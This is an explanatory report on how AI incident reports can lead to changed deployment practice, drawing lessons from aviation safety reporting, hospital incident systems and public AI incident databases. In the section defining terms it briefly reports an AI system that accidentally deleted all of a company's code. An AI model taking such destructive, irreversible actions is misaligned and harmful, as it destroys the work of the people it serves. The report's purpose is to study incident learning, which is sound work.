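# From AI incident reports to changed deployment practice

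## Incident reports and what it means to close the loop

Incident reporting means writing down what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, with a system and sending the record to someone whose job is to act on it. American aviation has had a national channel for this since 1976, and health services in several countries built theirs around 2000. Users, journalists and researchers now send accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) failures to public databases, and AI companies keep their own lists. Closing the loop means changing practice in response to a report, checking the change, and telling the person who reported. For an AI system, this means changing deployment practice, which is how people test, release, configure, monitor, restrict and withdraw the system, including its use inside the company that made it.

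### One report, followed through

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary Risk* (2005) describes a patient in a Pennsylvania hospital who went into cardiopulmonary arrest while wearing a yellow wristband. Clinicians nearly failed to rescue the patient because yellow meant "do not resuscitate" at that hospital. A nurse had put the band on by mistake. The nurse also worked at a nearby hospital, where yellow meant that nobody should draw blood from that arm. Another clinician caught the error in time, and the hospital reported the event to the state's reporting system.

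The state's staff surveyed the safety officers of every hospital and outpatient surgery centre in Pennsylvania rather than filing this as one nurse's slip. About a third of them, 139, replied, and their answers showed that anyone who worked at two hospitals could have made the same mistake. Nearly four in five used wristbands to carry clinical information. About one in seven used a band for "do not resuscitate", and just over half of those had picked blue, which other facilities used for diabetes, a pacemaker or a risk of falling. A pink band showed the patient's blood type at one facility and meant the patient must not receive blood at another.

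A task force of 11 Pennsylvania hospitals then wrote shared protocols (*State task force develops protocols for wristbands*, 2006). In September 2008 the American Hospital Association urged hospitals nationwide to use red wristbands for allergies, yellow for fall risk and purple for "do not resuscitate" (*Wristband standardization*, 2008). Nearly every state and the US military have since adopted a standard, according to the Patient Safety Authority's *Standardizing Patient Wristband Colors*. The Authority, the state agency behind the Pennsylvania system, traces the effort to an analyst who read that first report and thought the same thing would happen again.

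*Do Community Wristbands Present a Patient Safety Risk?* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2009) described further reports that some hospitals had switched to the new colours without throwing away the old bands, which clinicians were still putting on patients. The article also answered a safety officer who asked whether hospitals should remove charity wristbands too. The Authority found no event involving one in five years of reports, but still thought removing them might avoid confusion.

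### The steps and the terms

The wristband case shows most of the steps that must follow a report. Someone triages reports, sorting them by urgency and by what should be done with them. Someone investigates the conditions that allowed the event. The people who run the system take corrective action, a change intended to prevent a recurrence, and later check whether it worked. Then someone replies to the reporter. The WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) presents a similar series of steps, from "incident reported" to "future harm prevented", and acknowledges that few places in the world complete them.

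The last step, replying to the people who sent reports, helps keep new reports coming, because people stop reporting when they think nobody uses what they send.

An incident is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm or a breach of its intended limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which is an incident. If an engineer had spotted the faulty command before it ran, that would have been a near miss.

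Others define these terms differently. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both kinds of event. WHO reserves "near miss" for an incident that never reached the patient, such as when the wrong unit of blood is connected to a drip but someone notices before the transfusion begins. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, WHO calls that a no-harm incident. By this definition, the yellow wristband may not count as a near miss, because it was already on the patient's arm. Anyone comparing two collections of "near misses" should therefore first check what each one counts as a near miss.

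*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains that the case for collecting near misses rests on the premises that they share their causes with harmful events and that witnesses can describe conditions everyone would otherwise forget. Near misses are also far more common than harmful events. *An organisation with a memory* (2000), by an expert group for the British Department of Health, puts the figures for aviation at around 600 reported incidents, 30 serious incidents and 10 accidents for every fatal accident.

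Where a report is filed affects who can act on it. An incident database is a collection of incident records kept by a body that usually does not run the systems involved. Hospitals can use one to learn from incidents at other hospitals. An internal tracker is an organisation's own record of reported problems, with an owner and a status for each, so a manager can see which problems are still open and who is responsible for them. Pennsylvania's Authority kept a database, so it could publish guidance about wristbands, but the hospitals had to change the wristbands themselves.

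Even when someone is responsible for fixing a problem, the fix can be shallow. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) used a thermostat to distinguish two kinds of learning. A thermostat that turns on the heating to keep a room at 68°F corrects an error without questioning the setting, which Argyris called single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would also question whether 68°F was the right setting. For an organisation, this means correcting a procedure and also changing the assumptions and management decisions behind it. Reminding the nurse what yellow means would have been single-loop learning, whereas asking why every hospital chose its own colours was double-loop learning.

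Argyris thought most organisations suppress the second kind, often without noticing, and that this kind gets harder when somebody could get into trouble. One example was a large newspaper whose senior managers were fighting each other and hoped that a tighter financial information system would help. A year later some errors had gone, but the difficult ones remained and the new system hid them.

### The aviation system that others copied

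The American system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. Approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same spot and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

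The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. So NASA took over as a neutral party, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. The FAA still helps to fund it.

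Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. A federal rule, reproduced in NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using their reports in enforcement unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA can still record a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the breach must have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also have a clean enforcement record for the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days.

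Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter to clarify details. When they see a hazard, they send an alert, with identifying details removed, to whoever has the authority to deal with it, because NASA cannot order a repair. Some replies promise specific changes. In response to one alert, Los Angeles airport said the pavement met the standards but that it would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. An FAA office found that two charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and promised a correction. A third alert, about taxi instructions at Charlotte, led only to a promise that the airport would work with its controllers on giving correct instructions.

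By April 2026 the system had taken in over 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Analysts use the other reports for a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter. NASA also credits the system with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. As NASA concedes, nobody can count crashes that did not happen, so the evidence for the system is mostly a list of changes it contributed to.

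However, confidentiality means that nobody can write to the reporter six months later to say that the airport repainted the sign. NASA returns a strip torn from the form as proof that the reporter sent it, then erases the name and destroys the original report.

### What reports are for

WHO lists five functions of a reporting system. Conflicts come mainly from four of them: learning how to prevent harm, holding someone accountable, counting how often things go wrong, and warning others.

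The FAA's empty inbox shows that accountability can get in the way of learning, but that does not make accountability a mistake. In the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an American expert committee argued that the public has a right to know about deaths and serious injuries, and that requests for confidentiality seemed inappropriate in those cases. It wanted mandatory reporting for them and a separate, protected, voluntary system for lesser harm and near misses. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, found that systems serving both goals are rare, and likewise suggest building more than one.

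The British group disagreed on one detail, listing compulsory reporting as a feature of an effective system, along with keeping reports away from disciplinary and regulatory bodies. The two are compatible if the person who reads a report cannot punish the person who wrote it. Whether the reader has that power seems a more useful distinction than whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary, which predicts little about how many reports arrive. Around 1999, New York's compulsory programme received about 20,000 reports a year, while Colorado's had received 17 in its first two years.

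Ten years later, Colorado was receiving more than 1,000 reports. According to *Incident reporting and patient safety*, monthly totals mostly measure how willing staff are to report. The increase therefore doesn't show that Colorado's hospitals had become many times more dangerous, and report totals are a poor way to count incidents. A manager who has promised to lower the total can do so by discouraging staff from reporting.

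Warning is easier to combine with learning, but issuing a warning does not fix the problem. By 1999 NASA's staff had been sending alerts about problems with aircraft call signs for 23 years, and no agency had found a permanent solution. The staff did not campaign for one, because they thought they would lose their standing as an honest broker if they advocated particular fixes. NASA also removes identifying details from reports, so an airline could not use the system to find problems in its own operations. In 1997 the FAA began a second type of programme to address this, in which named reports go to a committee of the airline, the regulator and employees' representatives, which decides what to correct.

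### From aviation to medicine to AI

*To Err Is Human* and the British report *An organisation with a memory* both held up aviation as the model for hospitals. *An organisation with a memory* also distinguished passive learning, where people identify a lesson, from active learning, where they build it into daily practice, and said the "learning loop" often fails between the two. It quoted a British Airways safety manager, who said that in 1989 the airline had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of past investigations, most of only historic value.

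Ministers in London nevertheless moved quickly, accepting every recommendation and planning a compulsory national system by the end of 2001 (Hansard, 2000). The National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003 and was voluntary at first. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that it went on to collect over four million reports, amid doubts about how much anyone learned from them. The safety researcher Carl Macrae, in a comparison that WHO reprints, thinks medicine copied the wrong part of other industries' approach to reporting. Those industries concentrate on serious or surprising events and expect the investigation to supply the full picture, whereas hospitals asked staff to report everything and then charted the totals. One large hospital in the English Midlands gets 30,000 reports a year.

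The best known of the early AI incident collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which filter and publish submissions from the public. Wei and Heim call them good first steps, but find that they lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed for safety learning. Unlike hospital databases, which receive reports from hospitals, the AI Incident Database gets most of its top contributors from civil society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed adding compulsory and voluntary reporting channels to citizen reporting, and creating an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

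### How an AI system differs from a hospital ward

The wristband standard had to spread one hospital at a time, and old bands stayed in drawers. A company that runs a single model for all its customers can change it for everyone at once. This is probably the biggest advantage AI has over medicine in closing the loop, although it does not extend to copies that people have downloaded or to products that stay on an older version. It also makes a bad correction worse, because a developer's careless fix goes to every user at once, while a hospital that picks a confusing colour endangers only its own patients.

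Fixes to AI models also last less reliably than a fix such as a standard colour code. A new version of a model can lose a behaviour that engineers trained into the old one, or bring back a fault they thought they had removed, so a check on one version has to be repeated on the next.

The people involved in an AI incident each know different things about it. A nurse who reports an incident knows the ward, the shift and the equipment, but someone using an AI product sees only an answer on a screen. The business that built the product knows what instructions it gave the model, and the developer knows how it trained the model and may hold the logs. Wei and Heim compare this to pesticide incidents, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres and several government agencies each have part of the information. They also cite wildlife collisions in aviation, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of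 the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had submitted.

Logs may make up for some of this. Airlines have flight recorders, and hospitals have little to match them. But a recorder can show that a plane broke its altitude limit without showing why, as WHO points out, and investigators then need the pilot's account. With AI, the person giving the account is often a customer, who has no colleague to ask what happened to the complaint. A nurse can open the drawer and see whether the old yellow bands are still there, but a user who reports a harmful answer and gets a harmless one a month later can't tell whether the company fixed anything, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

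## What evaluations of hospital reporting systems found

Incident reports have led hospitals to make many specific changes and have helped regulators remove dangerous drugs from the market. Nobody has shown that reporting made hospital care safer overall, but evaluators rarely measured harm to patients well enough to tell whether it did.

### Forty-three studies

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, searched databases, 11 medical journals and the websites of patient safety organisations for studies published between January 1999 and March 2014. They included 43 studies, 30 of them from the United States or Britain. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding incidents, and the other 35 looked at what changed because of the reports.

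The reviewers chose studies for relevance and did not exclude weak ones, because much of this literature consists of departments describing their own improvement work. Departments have less reason to write up projects that failed, so the positive results are less impressive than they look.

Of the 35 studies of effects, 33 showed single-loop learning, meaning corrections that left management's assumptions unchanged. A Swiss intensive care unit for newborns and children introduced a standard prescription form and made staff double-check certain drugs. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, physicists hid the radiation treatment fields that a patient did not need, so that nobody could select one by mistake. A surgical unit at the same hospital gave "good catch" awards to staff who reported a hazard and helped prevent it. The programme began in 2007, and by 2012 the improvements linked to 25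 of the 29 awards were still in place.

Far fewer researchers checked whether patients were better off. The Swiss team did not evaluate its changes. A British children's hospital found that medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 per year after it required two people to check each dispensed drug. With so few errors, the number can change by three or four from one year to the next by chance alone.

Ten of the studies contained claims that might amount to double-loop learning, usually that the hospital's safety culture had improved. Stavropoulou and colleagues did not think any of the ten had enough evidence for it. They also found no study that examined whether reporting had exposed management causes of incidents, such as decisions about where to spend money. They allow that the researchers who did the studies may have missed some learning. Few of those researchers used any theory of how organisations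 learn, and a study that measures only immediate effects won't detect staff gradually becoming more willing to speak up.

Another weakness of several apparent successes is that the evidence of improvement is a fall in reports. At a secure hospital in Wales, staff used incident reports to find the times of day when violence and self-harm peaked. They then made staffing more flexible and started therapy groups, and reported incidents fell significantly over two years. That fall was probably real, because violence on a ward is hard to overlook and staff are often its victims. Another hospital gave pharmacists a way to page any doctor who entered a wrong prescription, and afterwards staff reported fewer prescribing errors. This fall is harder to interpret, because doctors may have made fewer errors or pharmacists may have been fixing them by pager without filing a report.

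### What staff reports miss

Researchers can find out how much staff leave out of their incident reports by reading the patients' records. In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) took a random sample of 1,006 admissions to a large hospital in England from the first five months of 2004. Five trained nurses checked the case notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre or an unexpected death. Three doctors then examined every record with at least one sign and judged whether an incident had occurred. Finally, the researchers looked up what staff had reported about the same patients.

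The two methods together turned up 324 incidents, and staff had reported 54 of them, or 17%. For incidents that harmed a patient the result was much worse, with 130 of the 136 missing from the reports. The share that staff reported also varied a great deal by type, as these figures from Sari and colleagues show:

| Type of incident | Found by either method | Reported by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 52 | 29 (56%) |
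| Drug problems | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Pressure ulcers | 13 | 3 (23%) |
| Unplanned readmissions | 85 | 0 |
| Infections | 44 | 0 |
| All incidents, including types not listed here | 324 | 54 (17%) |

The zeros are partly due to policy, because not every hospital expects staff to report readmissions and some log infections elsewhere. But staff reported only 39% of the 139 incidents they were always supposed to report. These figures come from one hospital, though it was hardly negligent, since it sent more reports than most to the national system.

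The case notes were incomplete too. Staff had reported 54 incidents, and reviewers found no trace of 21 of them in the notes. All 21 were minor. So the true total was probably above 324, and staff probably reported less than 17% of incidents.

Stavropoulou and colleagues describe a more favourable result for reporting in an Australian intensive care unit, where senior doctors had encouraged staff to file reports by discussing incidents on ward rounds. The reports revealed more preventable incidents than the case notes did, gave more context and took much less work. Equipment problems appeared only in the reports, perhaps because staff did not think a patient's record was the place to complain about a machine, while infections caught during care and unrelieved pain appeared only in the notes. A hospital that wants to know about both equipment problems and infections therefore needs more than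 one method. Across all eight comparisons, the reviewers found no firm evidence that reporting does better than the alternatives.

Such gaps also mean that report totals can rise while harm falls. Suppose a hospital has 300 incidents a month and staff report 17% of them, so managers see 51. A year later the hospital has cut incidents to 200, and staff, encouraged by the results, now report 34%. Managers see 68 reports, a third more than before, although patients are safer. On a ward where staff have given up on reporting, totals can fall while harm rises.

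Even if every error were reported, the reports would not show how many chances there were for something to go wrong. A ward with 40 drug errors may have given 4,000 doses or 40,000. The people who file reports also see only part of the hospital's work. *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, 2022) found that nurses had filed 84% of reports and doctors about 5%, in the studies that recorded the reporter's profession. A missed diagnosis is therefore much less likely to be reported than a wrong dose. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) reports that English regulators have nevertheless used the national reporting data to assess individual hospitals. Counts of AI incidents have the same flaw because they also depend on who notices a failure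 and who reports it.

### What medicine left out when it copied aviation

Reformers who wanted hospitals to learn like airlines liked to use the example of a defective orange wire. If an engineer finds one in an aircraft, the whole industry soon checks that wire in every aircraft of the type. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospitals built the forms, databases and categories for this kind of learning but not the practice of inquiry it depends on. Airlines had spent decades investigating serious accidents in a structured way before they added reporting systems. They had people whose job was to investigate short, often ambiguous reports and work with others to fix the underlying problems.

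On this view, much of the effort to improve hospital reports is misplaced. If a patient receives another patient's medicine, that fact alone justifies an investigation. A longer form would only add details that may be wrong, and would discourage people from reporting.

Macrae also objects to treating a rising number of reports as good news. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system, and staff could record common falls more simply. Repeated reports of the same kind suggest that the organisation is bad at learning, even though its staff are good at reporting. Airline safety investigators worry that an important report might get lost among too many others.

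He is much less concerned by the complaint that reports are biased. If managers warn staff about a hazard, staff will notice more examples and report more of them. The extra reports ruin the statistics but give investigators more examples to study. A hospital can use reports to compile statistics or to investigate hazards, but it can't expect the same reports to serve both purposes.

Airlines and hospitals also differ in who receives the report. An airline typically has a safety team, separate from operations, that answers directly to the board, and managers have to account for what they improved after each investigation. Hospital staff often report to their own boss, who may stop bad news from going further or use it to discipline someone. The editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety* adds that in practice, handling claims and complaints may dominate a hospital's local system.

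Eleven patient safety experts interviewed in the first half of 2014 reached similar conclusions about why hospital reporting had fallen short. Three had contributed to *To Err Is Human*, and three had worked on national reporting systems. The experts said there were too many reports for the few trained analysts to sort, and too little money and institutional support. They also said that doctors had never taken much part and that staff rarely saw anything happen after they reported. They regretted that hospitals had not made better use of electronic patient records, which might have flagged incidents automatically.

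One of them recalled that the American reformers knew somebody would have to analyse the reports and solve the problems, but had given little thought to how to do either or how to manage the volume of reports. Another complained that under American legal protections for reports, lawyers and administrators remove everything that could identify anyone, and nothing useful remains. This complicates any attempt to copy aviation's confidentiality, because details that identify a hospital may also explain the incident.

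These are the opinions of 11 people, seven of them American, and some were judging their own work. Macrae's essay is also an argument rather than a test, and he had a stake in one of the remedies, a national investigator for English health care. He had advised the parliamentary committee that recommended it and sat on the expert group for the new body. He also compares medicine with a success in aviation that NASA concedes nobody can measure directly.

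The closest thing to a test is *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016), which draws on interviews with 85 staff at a Canadian teaching hospital where two divisions used the same reporting software. In general internal medicine, most reports concerned falls and medication errors that had already happened, and an individual manager investigated each one. Staff got little feedback, and it was hard to connect any improvement to a report. In obstetrics and neonatology, staff also reported near misses and communication breakdowns. A team from several professions investigated, staff got feedback in several ways, and the researchers could trace particular changes to particular reports.

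Since the software was identical, something else must explain the difference, which supports Macrae's argument. But the divisions differed in more than their investigation teams. The researchers also point to the influence of lawsuits on practice, whether the professions trained together, and how the system was introduced. Management introduced it in internal medicine, whereas staff pushed for it in obstetrics and neonatology. The study shows that good follow-up produces more change, but not whether the changes worked, because the researchers did not measure harm to patients in either division.

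### The case for reporting

The best evidence that reports can change practice on a large scale comes from medicines. Research that Stavropoulou and colleagues include covers reports of suspected drug reactions that doctors and others sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1969 and 2002. Over that period, 75 drug products left the market because of safety concerns, and another 11 were given special prescribing conditions or restricted distribution. In Australia, reports linked the antibiotic flucloxacillin to liver damage, and its use fell significantly after health professionals learned of the link.

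Some of these hazards would probably have been hard to find any other way. If a side effect affects one patient in 20,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss it. Staff at a single hospital might see one case and not recognize its importance. Despite his criticism, Macrae includes a similar example among his cases of real learning, a 2008 English warning about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply for dialysis patients.

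Drug reporting also had advantages that most hospital systems lack. Everyone knew roughly what counted as a reportable event, and the regulator could act on a drug for the whole country. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting was more likely to improve safety where definitions were clear, as they were for drug reactions and blood transfusions. Drug reporting is the closest medical comparison for an AI model that its developer can change for everyone at once, and a better guide than reports of falls on a ward.

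Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018) give the fullest defence of hospital reporting in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*. Donaldson has a personal interest because he chaired the group behind *An organisation with a memory* when he was England's chief medical officer. The paper responds to researchers who want hospitals to study the care that goes right instead of concentrating on failures. They argue that a health service that cannot analyse the failures people already report is unlikely to cope with the far larger number of successes. They also think hospitals owe it to harmed patients to read the accounts of what happened to them.

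Carson-Stevens and colleagues' best example of improvement is from Wales, where one organisation used their method to analyse reports of errors with anticoagulants, the drugs that stop blood from clotting. The resulting project led to fewer delayed discharges and fewer cases of pneumonia caught in hospital. It also created demand for a change in the rules on anticoagulant care across the country. They concede that such projects are exceptions. They think reports have taught people a good deal about why care is unsafe, but health services have found few reliable ways to turn this into lasting improvement.

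They add that the effect is difficult to prove because any particular kind of serious harm is rare. Researchers have to measure a proxy, such as risky prescriptions, and neither funders nor leading journals care much for such measures. Hospitals also tend to make several changes at once. Trinity Health, an American group, introduced a reporting system across 36 hospitals and affiliates from 2001, and its death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 26% after January 2005. The group was also running other safety programmes, and its own researchers said they could not attribute the fall to the reports alone.

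### What newer reviews add

Later reviewers have mostly confirmed the earlier findings. Goekcimen and colleagues gathered 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. In only 15 of the studies did the researchers describe anything the hospitals had done to prevent another incident, and fewer than a third of the actions they detailed were strong. In the other studies, researchers mainly counted and classified the reports. However, the review excluded national systems and those for a single type of incident, such as transfusion errors. Stavropoulou and colleagues had found some of the better results in those systems, so the newer figures may understate how well reporting works in general.

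*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies on England published since 2015. In one survey of staff at five hospitals, a third of those who had filed a report thought the hospital had resolved the main problem, and 60% had seen similar incidents again. Another study covered reviews of patients' deaths at 222 hospital organisations. Nearly half of the organisations had shared the lessons internally or planned to, but only 17 had shared them with anyone outside or planned to. Louch and colleagues see much the same criticisms of each English policy since 2003. Macrae is one of the reviewers, so this is not wholly independent support for his argument.

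Figures on how often a report leads to action vary widely, probably because studies count different things as action. In Finland, only 2.7% of 16,019 reports led to a written recommendation on preventing a repeat, according to a study that Goekcimen and colleagues cite. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) found an improvement action in 83% of 1,973 reports from two hospitals. The Estonian figure includes any documented action, such as a change to the care of the patient concerned, whereas the Finnish figure covers only written recommendations. Neither figure shows whether anyone carried out the actions or recommendations.

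Some of the newer positive findings are also weaker than they sound. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Guidelines Implemented by Health Care Professionals*, a 2024 review of 13 articles on specialised units such as intensive care, calls the outcomes positive mainly because staff reported more incidents. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services*, an evaluation from South Africa's Western Cape, concludes that a new system improved patient safety, chiefly through attempts to change staff behaviour. One strength of the system was prompt investigation, with the most serious cases typically closed in four days. But the evaluation relied on 15 interviews and the system's own records of 577 incidents, and those records cannot show how much harm patients suffered before and after the system was introduced.

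### Unproven or ineffective?

Bad measurement explains most of this literature's failure to find a benefit from reporting. To show that reporting does not work, a study would have to compare harm in hospitals that act on reports with harm in similar hospitals that do not, and find no difference. Stavropoulou and colleagues describe no such comparison among their 43 studies. It would be hard to arrange now in the United States, where nearly 90% of hospitals track adverse events. A health service could still set up investigation teams in different hospitals in different years and read samples of case notes from before and after each team started. Sari and colleagues already recommend that hospitals consider checking samples of notes routinely.

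There is a little negative evidence. A Canadian hospital ran teaching sessions to prevent transfusions of the wrong blood type, but the rate of these incidents did not change. This is evidence against the teaching more than against the reports that had revealed the problem.

*What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* (2012) describes limited evidence that hospital inpatients in England became measurably safer over the previous decade, when the country built its national reporting system. A very large benefit from reporting would probably have shown up, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed because the available methods were poor at detecting change. The exceptions were two hospital infections, MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*, for which the health service had specific measures. Infections were also among the incidents that staff never reported in the hospital Sari and colleagues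 studied, so the national reporting system may have captured little of the harm on which England showed progress.

The evidence therefore supports reporting as a way to discover hazards, especially rare ones and equipment faults. The evidence is strongest for systems that cover a defined set of events and give someone both the time to investigate and the power to make changes. Most hospitals instead built systems in which staff report everything to a central office that mostly counts the reports, and the evidence for these is weakest. Collecting reports on that scale also takes a lot of staff time. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the forms took up the working time of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service.

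## What AI incident databases collect and who uses it

Public AI incident databases depend mostly on journalists, so their entries contain what an outsider could find out, whereas hospital staff who report an incident were usually on the ward when it happened. Researchers use the database entries a good deal, and there are some signs of use in policy work. There is very little evidence that developers repair systems because of them.

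### From news story to database entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when somebody submits a link. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Named contributors, 123 in all, sent 4,932 of them, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most submissions were news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors mostly read about an incident and then send in the article, though a few set up keyword alerts or search the foreign press with translation software.

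Human editors then decide whether the article describes an incident, which they define as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, they can add an entry before anyone has proved what the AI system did. They put reports of the same event under one number, with a title, a description and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Anyone can download the collection. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues who work on the database, described about 750 incidents. By mid-2026 the collection held 1,460, nearly double that number.

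Annotators add further labels to some entries. One scheme, from CSET, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault may have caused the harm. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 incidents and Goals, Methods, and Failures to 188. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the schemes hosted on the database covers the whole database.

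Many entries concern the misuse of AI systems rather than a malfunction. In September 2026 the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed five recent additions. Two were about American police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. In a third, a man had allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, and in a fourth, an attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. Only the fifth, about a false statement in a patient's medical record, described an error by an AI system. Developers can still respond to misuse, for example by restricting access or detecting suspicious use, but there may be no faulty component to find.

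### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has built a larger collection with much less human labour. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor separates incidents, where AI led to harm, from hazards, where AI could plausibly lead to harm. "Hazard" is broader than "near miss" because it includes circumstances in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

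OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor has worked since November 2024. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if an event first classed as an incident has three articles and the models class two of them as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Between 10 and 30 events a day remain (OECD gives both figures).

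Another model writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as the country, the type of harm, its severity and who was affected. It works from three articles, which the software picks by each outlet's rank in its own country. The software then finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model checks whether any of them should be grouped with it. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims.

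The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the models write the summary and fill in the fields when they add the event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This makes the monitor a poor place to look for causes, because investigators seldom know why something happened within four days. A court ruling or a regulator's findings may come a year later, and the original entry will probably still contain what newspapers wrote in the first week. The AI Incident Database has no such cut-off. In September 2026, its home page included a police case taken from a television station's October 2022 story.

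Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor as of mid-2026. The monitor's software often creates several entries for one event, so the count does not mean it covers six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that its definition includes potential harm, but only from events that have become public.

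The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own, so a trend that appears in both has not been independently confirmed. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that a language model rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT reports that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other, but it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative because the underlying reports are voluntary and vary in quality.

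### What an engineer would still need

The medical incident on the database's home page shows how much information is missing. Australia's public broadcaster reported in August 2026 that an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, had falsely recorded that a patient took illegal drugs. A patient talking to a journalist can supply almost none of what the program's maker would want in order to prevent a repeat: the recording or transcript, the model version, the clinic's settings and whether the doctor had checked the draft. If the system had been an agent that could act on its own, the maker would also need to know which tools it had used.

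The fields in the databases suit purposes other than changing deployment practice. For example, users of the OECD monitor can filter entries by country, industry, type of harm, group affected, business function, the system's task and its degree of autonomy. These filters are useful to a policy analyst, but none covers the model version, configuration, logs or tools.

An entry in the AI Incident Database has no owner in the way an item on an internal tracker does. The database names the alleged developer and deployer, but being named does not oblige a company to investigate or reply. NASA's analysts phone people who submit reports to get more details, but this would seldom help here because a volunteer who submits a news article usually knows nothing beyond what is in it.

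The database's other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software security flaw a single public identifier so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. The AI Incident Database instead assigns its identifiers to events. Paeth and colleagues describe several entries about crashes involving the same car models, some with different causes, such as braking unexpectedly on a highway or misreading a sign. Reports often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one crash from another, so one entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. An engineer cannot tell from such an entry how many faults need fixing.

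Better forms would help, but organizations differ on what the forms should collect. In its draft templates, the European Commission asks for a product's serial or batch number and software version, while CSET has proposed attaching technical documentation about the model. The OECD's reporting framework focuses more on how people were using the system. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to disagreement about what reports are for, since a report meant to flag a case for investigation can be much shorter than one meant to explain it.

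### What the editors could not establish

Some facts would be missing even if companies had to report everything. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers do not always know what happened. Customers may have adapted the model or connected it to other software. Logs may omit the relevant inputs, or someone may have corrupted or destroyed them.

Establishing that an AI system caused a harm is harder still, because somebody has to show that the harm would not have occurred without the system, and nobody can rerun the event to check. Severity is also uncertain. Annotators applying CSET's scheme often could not tell whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred or was merely possible, and they disagreed with one another. Clearer definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experience.

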